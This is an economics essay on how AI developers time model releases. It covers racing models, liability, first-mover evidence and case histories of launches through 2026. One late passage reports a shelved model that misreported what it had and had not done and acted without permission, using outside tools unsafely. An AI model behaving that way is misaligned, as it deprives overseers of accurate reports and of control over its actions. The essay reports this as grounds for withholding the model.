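In the model of Choi and colleagues, each firm keeps its test results private, but everyone sees how a released product performs. Bobtcheff and colleagues instead study a race in which only the first firm to invest earns anything. The firms are all considering the same project, which is either good or bad for all of them. A firm may privately learn that the project is bad, in which case it drops out.

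A firm that would be the first to move has to consider why its rivals haven't. They may still be investigating, or one of them may have found a fatal flaw and said nothing. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning is a sign that the prize may be worth less than it seemed. This gives each firm a reason to investigate for longer.

Suppose two firms can each pay 0.7 for a project that has a 50% chance of being good and returns 1 if it is. If it is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 0.8 a year. When the firms publish every failure immediately, both plan to invest after 0.53 years. When they publish nothing, neither invests before 1.06 years, so secrecy at least doubles the wait.

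Yet publishing doesn't make the firms better off. They learn faster but use the time saved to invest sooner, and competition drives expected profit to zero whether or not they publish. Publishing also doesn't change the share of bad projects that go ahead, which is 43% with these numbers. An official who worries about failures more than the firms do would prefer secrecy, but only because it delays the losses.

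These results assume that firms are equally open about their failures. If Alder publishes fewer of its failures than Birch, Alder learns faster and gains an advantage in the race. So a developer that reveals the faults it finds may help a less candid competitor.

Secrecy about capabilities can have the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider how fast two firms develop their models, which is a different decision from when to release them. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable model gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing all the time stops being an equilibrium, and holding development to the pace of safety research remains one. In between, either outcome can last, much as in the fear-of-missing-out case. (Tan's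 developers couldn't reduce the risk by holding back, whereas here joint restraint removes it.)

In a middle-range example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant risk of 0.9 in Fudenberg and Koh's notation, each firm gets 0.40 if both hold back and 0.345 if they race. A firm that stops holding back also gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once, so it has no reason to do so. If its rival never noticed, it would get 0.417. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that when firms can't see each other's models until after deployment, restraint in this middle range survives only if the delay is short.

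### When a release cannot be withdrawn

The analysis so far assumes that a developer can take an unsafe model off the market after one accident. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, asks how much this ability matters to a planner who decides for society. The planner chooses what share of people use AI in the first period, and wider use makes any hidden harm more likely to show.

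Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 5 if the technology is harmful. The net loss of 4 matches the liability in Alder's case. With a 22% chance of harm and no chance to learn more, the planner would keep the technology off the market, because the expected damage of 1.1 (0.22 × 5) exceeds the benefit of 1. If use reveals the harm and the planner can reverse the decision, the best choice is full use at once. If the decision is irreversible, the best choice is about 44% of full use, which gives a fair chance of finding the harm without exposing everyone to it permanently.

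If the chance of harm is lowered to 15%, a planner who cannot learn would choose full use immediately. If the planner can learn but cannot reverse the decision, the best level of use falls to about 71%. According to Gans, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn.

This argument for early use depends on people learning about the risks by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose work Gans is answering, assumed that this knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone adopts the technology. In that case there is no reason to release a product to study it, and irreversibility can only favour waiting. Both kinds of learning plausibly happen with AI. A laboratory can check whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but Gans doubts that it can predict how people will change their behaviour once a product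 is widely used, such as whether students will lose motivation.

Besides revealing harm, a partial release can give defenders time to prepare. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes the case of a bank that gets a new AI model before attackers do and uses the time to repair its software. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on the losses from delay.

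A developer without competitors has much more reason to wait if it can't withdraw a release. Choi and colleagues note that an irreversible release has no information value, because the firm can't act on what it learns. If Alder has to pay for the damage again in the second period, releasing immediately is worth 2 - 10λ instead of 2 - 6λ. With the 80% test, Alder then releases immediately only if λ is below 0.122, about half the earlier threshold.

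A second round of liability can also end the race between Alder and Birch. In the example with perfect tests, where both rushed at k = 0.7, it would cost each firm 0.44 on average if both released early, and more if only one did. Being first is worth at most 0.39, even to a firm that keeps the entire market, so both would wait for their test results at every value of k.

This incentive to wait depends on the developer paying for damage for as long as it lasts. A company that publishes open weights can't recall the copies, but it may not have to pay for what people later do with them. If Alder pays only for the first accident, its incentives are much the same as when it could withdraw the model. At k = 0.7, both firms again release early, and the public bears the second-period damage.

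## Does being first last in the AI market?

Qi and Choi and colleagues assume a market share for the first developer rather than measuring it. Economists have tried to measure it in older industries, and AI now has four years of sales and usage figures.

### How an early developer could keep its customers

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three ways for a pioneer to stay ahead. It can keep a lead in technology, acquire scarce assets before anyone else, or retain customers because switching to a later brand would take money or effort. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) adds network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as others join. These effects are strong for a messaging app but weak for a chatbot, which answers your question equally well whether or not your colleagues use it.

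Switching costs look like a more promising source of lasting advantage. A buyer may spend money adapting to a product, learn its quirks, or sign a contract with a penalty for leaving. Someone who just asks a chatbot questions has done little of this and can easily switch to another. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, is harder to replace. Choi and colleagues point out that an agent learns its user's preferences and habits, which a new supplier's agent would have to learn again. These costs grow with use, so a developer gains much more from them with a year's head start than with a week's.

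Reputation could also favour the early firm. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, credit the economist Richard Schmalensee with the argument that buyers who know the first brand works have a reason not to risk trying the second. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT's popularity with consumers as a flywheel that speeds up the use of AI at work.

Default placement means a product is already there when the customer opens a device or an office program. It mostly helps companies that were large before chatbots existed. Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office suite, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its software. *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), from the expense-management company Ramp, argues that this gives them an indirect lock-in that specialist AI companies lack. This advantage does not depend on who launched a model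 first.

### Does user data make the lead grow?

An early lead could grow if user data improved the product and the better product attracted more users. Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* why this loop is often weak.

How long a first mover's advantage lasts depends largely on how soon extra data stop helping. Suppose one developer, Alder, has 100 million users and another, Birch, has 20 million. If each additional user's data were as useful as the last, Birch would have learned a fifth as much as Alder. But if learning levels off, so that n million users yield n / (n + 5) of everything there is to learn, Alder has 95% of it and Birch has 80%. Birch might close that gap with a better algorithm or a lower price. Hagiu and Wright illustrate this levelling off with the smart thermostat, which quickly learns what temperatures a household likes. Nest, which made the first one, now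 has strong competitors.

A first mover's data can go out of date, and rivals can sometimes buy a substitute. An entrant with more to learn gains more from each new customer, so it can afford to offer a better deal. It may also copy the leader's improvements without having the data. Language models are especially exposed to copying because a competitor can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic programmed its Claude Fable 5 model to pass sensitive requests related to distillation to a weaker model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

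The data a product collects from one user may improve it only for that user. A chatbot's memory of your past conversations makes you less likely to leave, but it doesn't attract new users.

The data feedback loop is strongest where rare cases matter a lot. A driver-assistance system that is 99.99% accurate is worth far more than one that is 99% accurate, and closing that gap takes an enormous number of miles of driving. AI models also receive many unusual requests that developers can't easily anticipate, which is why the Portuguese competition authority, cited by Choi and colleagues, takes the data argument seriously.

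However, user data does not seem decisive. ChatGPT has had the largest audience since the market took off, yet OpenAI has not pulled steadily ahead in quality. On 28 October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that a Google model, then open only to selected users, had taken first place on its index. Three weeks later the tester ranked Google's latest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

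### Do better models and more money favour the leader?

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines how the economics of AI models shapes competition. Choi and colleagues credit Korinek and Vipra with the idea that a laboratory could get too far ahead for rivals to catch up if its models speed up work on their successors. The Next Web reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

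But this advantage begins when the developer's own staff can use the model, and a public release adds little to it. A release may even reduce it, because engineers at rival companies may be able to subscribe to the same tool. So this advantage gives a developer a reason to finish its model early but not to launch it early.

Early revenue can also pay for larger training runs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models has grown exponentially, which makes it harder for new firms to enter. Yet as those costs rose, OpenAI's leading share of the market for running language models fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Market concentration, measured by adding up the squares of the market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. This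 is equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five.

Investors have also backed later entrants. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 reportedly valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its last private round.

### What happened to pioneers in other industries

Until the 1990s, most studies found that pioneers had a large advantage. In one widely used business database, their average market share was 29%. Another study, which Golder and Tellis also review, found that the second brand to enter a market could expect 71% of the pioneer's share. With only two brands, that would give the pioneer 58% of the market, close to the 60% in Qi's example.

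Golder and Tellis suspected that these figures were too high. The databases covered only surviving businesses, and in one of them managers decided whether their own firm had been a pioneer. More than half said yes, including several competitors selling the same kind of product.

Golder and Tellis searched hundreds of old articles and books to find the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, such as sewing machines, video recorders and light beer. They preferred sources written when each product was new. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers (47%) had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under their original brand. Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, and only four still led their markets.

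Counting only the pioneers that survived makes pioneering seem almost twice as rewarding as it was. The 19 survivors had an average market share of 19%, but the other 17 pioneers had none, so the average for all 36 was 10%.

The most successful firms usually entered after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis use the term "early leader" for the firm with the largest market share when sales first took off. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Only 8% of them failed. They held an average market share of 28%, and more than half still led their categories. In personal computers, for example, IBM entered in 1981, six years after the pioneer, MITS.

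ChatGPT is closer to an early leader than a pioneer, since companies were selling chatbots long before 2022. That is encouraging for OpenAI, but it has little bearing on whether to launch a particular model a week before a rival does.

Market share may also be the wrong measure, because a firm that is alone in a market has all of it for a while, whether or not it makes money. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1997 analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon, who found that studies using market share were far more likely to report a first-mover advantage. When they excluded those studies and some others with doubtful methods, they found no advantage. In 2003, Boulding and Christen found that going first lowered long-run profits on average.

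Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a well-run firm may enter early but succeed for other reasons. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1998) therefore suggested linking research on entry dates with research on firms' resources.

The most relevant finding for AI is that pioneers do better where the market and the technology change slowly. Suarez and Lanzolla argued this in 2005, and a later study of European mobile networks supports them. The pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits than their followers, but they lost both advantages when the third generation arrived. AI developers go through several generations of models in the time mobile networks took to move from the second generation to the third.

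### Consumer apps

ChatGPT is the best evidence that an early lead in AI can last. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later, Google's parent company Alphabet said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

These numbers aren't directly comparable because a monthly count includes many occasional users whom a weekly count misses. If 60% of Gemini's monthly users opened it in any given week, it would have 600 million weekly users, half of OpenAI's weekly total.

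ChatGPT's audience grew by about half in roughly a year, from just over 800 million, and Gemini's grew at about the same rate from 650 million. So Google isn't catching up in relative terms, although it has built a very large audience from a later start, probably with help from default placement.

Loyalty is hard to judge from such totals, because many people may use both apps and new users may be replacing those who leave. Attention can shift quickly. Visits to Anthropic's Claude.ai rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

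### Business customers

OpenAI, the early leader, has already lost first place among businesses to Anthropic. Ramp uses its customers' transactions to track which American companies pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the sample covers more than 85,000 businesses and that any payment during the month counts as adoption. Anthropic's share was below 1% in mid-2023 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*). The later figures come from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (Ramp), *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

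| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI also gained customers over the year. Anthropic overtook it partly because many businesses now pay both. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16% of businesses, up from 8% a year before. By October 2026 it was at least 28.6%, because the two companies' shares added up to 85.4% while only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI.

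Kharazian suggests the overlap may exist because different teams prefer different tools, or because companies are trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If most were trying out a supplier, the overlap should eventually shrink, but so far it has grown. Either way, a customer that already pays two suppliers can easily move work from one to the other. Ramp reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had gone further and switched from another AI vendor.

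Customer counts are a poor guide to revenue, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in Ramp's data. But Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, and its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

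Anthropic's lead may not last either. In October, the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. Prices are also falling, so each customer is worth less unless it buys more. Ramp's index of what businesses pay per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) fell 41% between March and September 2026. Some companies now set cheaper models as the default for their staff.

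Ramp's sample leaves out companies outside the US and undercounts Google, since many businesses get Gemini as part of Workspace. An early supplier could also benefit a lot if large companies with negotiated contracts switch more slowly.

### Coding tools

Programmers appear to be the least loyal customers. Anthropic launched Claude Code in May 2025, about four years after GitHub introduced its Copilot assistant. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that by early 2026 Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools and annualised revenue of $2.5 billion.

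Models also lose customers fastest in coding. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier version's share of programming work on OpenRouter halves in nine weeks, compared with 29 weeks for role-play. They find no decline in translation. They attribute the difference to programmers caring more about capability, since a coding agent fails when its model makes a mistake. Turnover in coding matters for the whole business market because engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

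Customers show some loyalty that test scores can't explain. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular in early 2025 even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (73%, against 60%). Perhaps Claude was better in ways the test missed, or it worked better with particular coding tools, or people trusted the name. The same data show that users of two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, divided their work among several developers' models.

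In June 2026, OpenAI offered business customers two free months of its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic raised the weekly limits on Claude Code by 50%. The Next Web interpreted both offers as attempts to lock programmers in. The offers make more sense if the companies expect some new users to stay, but they would hardly be necessary if programmers were already locked in.

### One model's date or the company's position?

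When a developer replaces its own model, customers often stay with the company. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of spending on paid models on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. Fradkin found no obvious change in the use of the main rival models at the time, so most of the customers who left it probably switched to its successor. In consumer apps, the developer usually switches users by making the new model the default on release day.

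OpenAI's GPT-4o shows the limits of this loyalty. Its share of OpenRouter revenue peaked at 18%, then fell in steps as rivals released new models, and was below 1% a year after launch.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model version loses about 96% of its value relative to the market in a year, while the capability that a developer carries into its next models loses 40% to 50%. Developers have to keep investing to maintain even this more durable advantage, which is consistent with OpenAI's loss of first place among business customers.

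The advantage of being early belongs mainly to the company rather than to any one model. It is largest in consumer apps, where OpenAI has led for four years. It is smaller among businesses, where a rival with under 1% of customers in 2023 overtook OpenAI in less than three years. Being first with one model seems to bring an advantage of weeks or a few months.

A developer can still have a good reason to hurry, because a model gets most of its market share while it is new. On OpenRouter, a frontier version's share falls by about 7% a week. If rivals' release dates stayed the same, a model launched two weeks late would lose its two best weeks, or about 13% of the share it would collect over its life. The loss in dollars would be closer to 5%, because the market was growing about twelvefold a year, so the same share was worth more in later weeks.

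This loss comes from the delay itself, and it would be almost the same whether a rival launched the day before or the day after. Zhang and colleagues predict how quickly versions lose share from capability and demand alone, with no bonus for launching first, and their predictions match the actual rates on average across twelve kinds of use. Their data can't rule out a small bonus, or a gain in publicity or fundraising. But Alder has much less to gain from launching one day before Birch than Qi's model assumes, so the pressure to launch before a rival is weaker too.

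## What do past launches show about developers' reasons?

Reporters have found that companies brought several launches forward with a competitor in mind, even though launching a day before a rival seems to be worth little. They have also found companies that held a model back while competitors were pulling ahead.

### ChatGPT and the chatbot Anthropic held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that the company had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, early in 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November its executives changed their minds and gave staff about two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. Some executives worried that a rival's chatbot would appear before GPT-4.

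This is close to ideal evidence because it includes two dates and a reason for moving from one to the other, although it comes from anonymous insiders rather than a document. Roose's sources also said the executives thought feedback on the older model would help them improve GPT-4. That innocent reason explains why OpenAI was willing to release an older model, but not why it set a two-week deadline.

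Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the company held back the first version of Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race, a decision he calls "very commercially expensive". *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, an action too expensive for a company that only pretends to care about safety. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

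Amodei's account makes Anthropic look good, but the company gave much the same explanation in 2023, when it wrote that it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic, then a research company less than two years old with no consumer product, was not ready to serve millions of people.

By holding Claude back, Anthropic may even have hastened ChatGPT's release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. This resembles the "fear of missing out" in Choi and colleagues' model, where a firm hurries only because it expects its rival to move. Anthropic's restraint could have reassured OpenAI only if OpenAI had known about it and believed it would last.

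### Google and Microsoft in February 2023

ChatGPT alarmed Google enough for it to declare a "code red" (Goldman, 2025). On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

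Nadella's remark leaves little doubt that Microsoft saw this as a contest, but it doesn't show that either company changed its date. Google had already scheduled a search event in Paris for 8 February, and Microsoft had been working on the new Bing for months.

Google did not hurry Bard's release, though it may have hurried the announcement. Only selected testers could use the chatbot on 6 February, and the public got access on 21 March. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, but the mistake did almost no harm to anyone except shareholders.

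Microsoft let in users from a waiting list straight away. Long conversations soon produced hostile and bizarre replies, so within two weeks the company limited each chat to five exchanges. You could call this a rushed launch, or a staged release that worked as intended, since Microsoft found and limited the fault while most people were still waiting for access.

### GPT-4o and a week of testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had published the conference date weeks earlier, so OpenAI could choose that day without inside information.

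*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date before the safety team began its tests for catastrophic risks, and that the team had one week to complete them. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team that ran the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but conceded that it had been "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

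These reports are good evidence that the launch date determined the length of testing, when it should have been the other way round. They are weaker evidence of why OpenAI chose that date. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May to get ahead of Google. So far this is only one side's claim.

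The best innocent explanation is that GPT-4o was cheap enough to run that OpenAI could offer it to free users, which was a good reason to launch it as soon as it was ready. But the voice assistant that OpenAI demonstrated in May was not ready. It reached its first small group of paying users only at the end of July, after the company postponed it to improve, among other things, its ability to refuse certain content. As with Bard, the presentation date seems to have been harder to move than the date when people could use the product.

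### Shorter tests at OpenAI

By 2025, short testing periods seemed to extend beyond one model. Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported in April, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that some testers were getting only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI was about to release. Her sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing periods.

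A week is enough for some tests. A team can run thousands of prepared questions about biological weapons overnight and compare the score with the previous model's. It takes longer to find out what a person can get a model to do with the right tools and a lot of practice. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test of o3 could easily have missed a similar capability.

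OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster. It could also have pointed out that developers now update their models much more often. If a new version differs little from the last, most of the old test results still apply, and six months of tests would be a waste. That argument is weaker for o3, which was far more capable than its predecessor.

The trend hasn't gone in only one direction, since METR had four weeks with GPT-5 that August, longer than some testers had with o3. The *Financial Times* report describes a general practice and how the people subject to it felt. It doesn't identify an earlier and a later launch date for o3, so it is stronger evidence that the company was hurrying than that it timed the launch strategically.

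### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, postponing projects such as advertising so that OpenAI could focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI denied that the memo had determined the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that companies such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom had been testing the model for "several weeks". This supports her account, because OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo.

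However, The Verge reported shortly before the launch that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and had brought it forward because of Google. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a postponement so that they could improve the model. Simo's account of how long the work took doesn't contradict either report, since a model can take many months to build and still come out two weeks early. If all of these accounts are right, OpenAI moved the launch by a few weeks at most. Nobody reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned safety test.

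### Two launches on one morning

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, but that Anthropic moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier.

This is a clear case of preemption, and it had almost no effect on safety, because launching 15 minutes early doesn't force anyone to skip a test. Outside testers did have little time with Opus 4.6, but the company must have set that schedule well before the morning of the launch.

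It is harder to say how both companies chose the same day. Developers often brief reporters and customers before a launch, so either company could have heard of the other's plans. The Super Bowl, America's most expensive advertising slot, could also have led both to choose that week. It took place three days later, and Anthropic was running commercials that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

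### Google's missing flagship and its busy autumn

Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 suggests that competition doesn't always make developers hurry. In May, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the new flagship model would arrive in June. Google then moved the launch to July to collect more feedback from early testers, according to a Business Insider account relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By mid-July the model still hadn't been released.

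Babu, citing Bloomberg, wrote for Reuters that Google had changed the model's training data in late June to improve its programming, with disappointing results. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing stronger models. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% after the Bloomberg report, and *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (Sophia and Cai) described growing unease among investors. Google kept waiting despite strong commercial reasons to release something.

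Google discarded several candidates for its flagship model because they weren't enough of an improvement on its own cheaper Flash models, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. This is the most likely reason for the flagship's delay. Google could improve the Flash line quickly because small models need less computing power to modify and several teams could try different approaches in parallel. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) gives a more ordinary cause, unhappy staff. Google also said it was in discussions with the US government, which may have slowed the launch.

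None of this shows that Google was unusually cautious about safety. Competition may have caused part of the delay, because a flagship model that lagged behind its rivals in programming would have embarrassed the company. Similarly, in Dutta and colleagues' model, a firm that is behind can do better by waiting until it has the stronger product.

Google eventually cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (The News International, 2026). It then released three Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Google announced Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and opened it to everyone on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October for selected users. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly more capable than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task.

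Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters as writing that Google was "seeking to regain ground" with Argon. That description of the company's position is reasonable, but it is Reuters's interpretation, not something Google admitted.

The rapid sequence also has a good technical explanation. Lundy reported in July, in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, that Gemini 4 was in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. After that stage, a developer can train several versions from the same base. Google had also announced a change in how it would deploy new models. So it could have released all three in seven weeks without bringing any of them forward.

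### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped it. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

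The evidence of motive is unusually good because Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record and cited specific test results as her reasons. The decision also fits what OpenAI had been doing for months. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported an earlier delay in August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

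But dropping GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.1 Astra would mostly have taken customers from those models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers went without an upgrade for perhaps a few weeks. Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it had no other product to sell.

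OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the model. A business that gives an AI agent a task needs to know whether the agent did it, so a model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's interests and the public's therefore largely coincided. We would learn more about developers' reasons if one shelved a model that its customers loved but that was dangerous to outsiders.

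### How often would launches coincide by chance?

Rival launches can fall in the same week by chance, though news stories often treat this as a sign of a race. If a developer's rivals make 30 launches a year between them, on dates unrelated to its own plans, the seven days centred on its launch will contain 30 × 7 / 365 = 0.58 rival launches on average. For independent events, the chance that those seven days contain none is e^(-0.58), or 56%. The developer's launch therefore has a 44% chance of falling within three days of a rival's even if nobody is racing.

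Companies rarely launch at weekends. That doesn't change the 44%, since any seven-day window contains five working days, but it makes coincidences on the same day more common. With 260 working days a year, the chances are:

| Rival launches a year | Same day | Within three days | Within a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 3% | 16% | 32% |
| 30 | 11% | 44% | 72% |
| 60 | 21% | 68% | 92% |

How often launches fall close together by chance depends heavily on what counts as a launch. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts only distinct flagship models and major new versions. It lists 44 from five developers between early 2023 and mid-2026, including 11 from OpenAI. OpenAI's rivals therefore made about nine a year, so an OpenAI launch would fall within three days of a rival's by chance about one time in six. That chance would be much higher if the count included small models, point releases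 and more companies.

The shared launch date in February 2026 is weak evidence of deliberate timing by itself, because with many launches, some are likely to share a date by chance. If rivals launched nine times a year, there was a 32% chance that at least one of OpenAI's 11 launches would fall on the same date as a rival's. With 30 rival launches a year, the chance is 72%. The report that Anthropic moved its announcement by 15 minutes is much better evidence.

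Launches also fall close to other kinds of events, such as stock market filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI did so on 8 June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the day after OpenAI filed. The dates are equally consistent with a race, in which Anthropic wanted to draw attention away from OpenAI's filing, and with a fundraising motive, in which it wanted to impress its future shareholders.

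A launch just before a rival's event is much stronger evidence of deliberate timing when the event's date was already public than when two unannounced launches fall in the same week. If OpenAI had picked a working day at random to release GPT-4o, it would have had a 1 in 260 chance of choosing the day before Google's conference. If rivals hold ten such events a year, the chance of landing on the day before any of them is only about 4%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference.

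### Testing Qi's predictions

Qi predicts that frontier releases will cluster, and calls four launches in November 2025 the most striking confirmation. Qi says they came within six days, but the dates Qi gives span twelve days: GPT-5.1 from the 12th, xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th.

If all developers together make 30 launches a year at random, a given launch has an 8% chance of being followed by at least three others within twelve days. That would produce a cluster like November's about twice a year. With the narrower count in *Plotting AI model release cadence*, about 13 launches a year, chance would produce one only every nine years or so. But November's launches should then be counted by the same rule, which leaves out xAI. If it also leaves out point releases such as GPT-5.1, only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 remain, and two launches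 six days apart are unremarkable.

Even a real cluster of launches wouldn't confirm Qi's model, because the model's payoffs imply one early release and one much later. Launches in the same week fit Smirnov and Wait's version better, where the follower responds at once.

Qi's other predictions concern the pace and manner of releases.

**More competitors should shorten the gaps between releases.** Qi notes that 29 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This example covers only one company, whose money, staff and computing power also grew enormously in those years, which could explain the faster pace. *Plotting AI model release cadence* finds that only two of the five developers it covers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were speeding up by mid-2026. That counts against the prediction that new rivals make every established developer release faster, although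 Google sped up soon afterwards.

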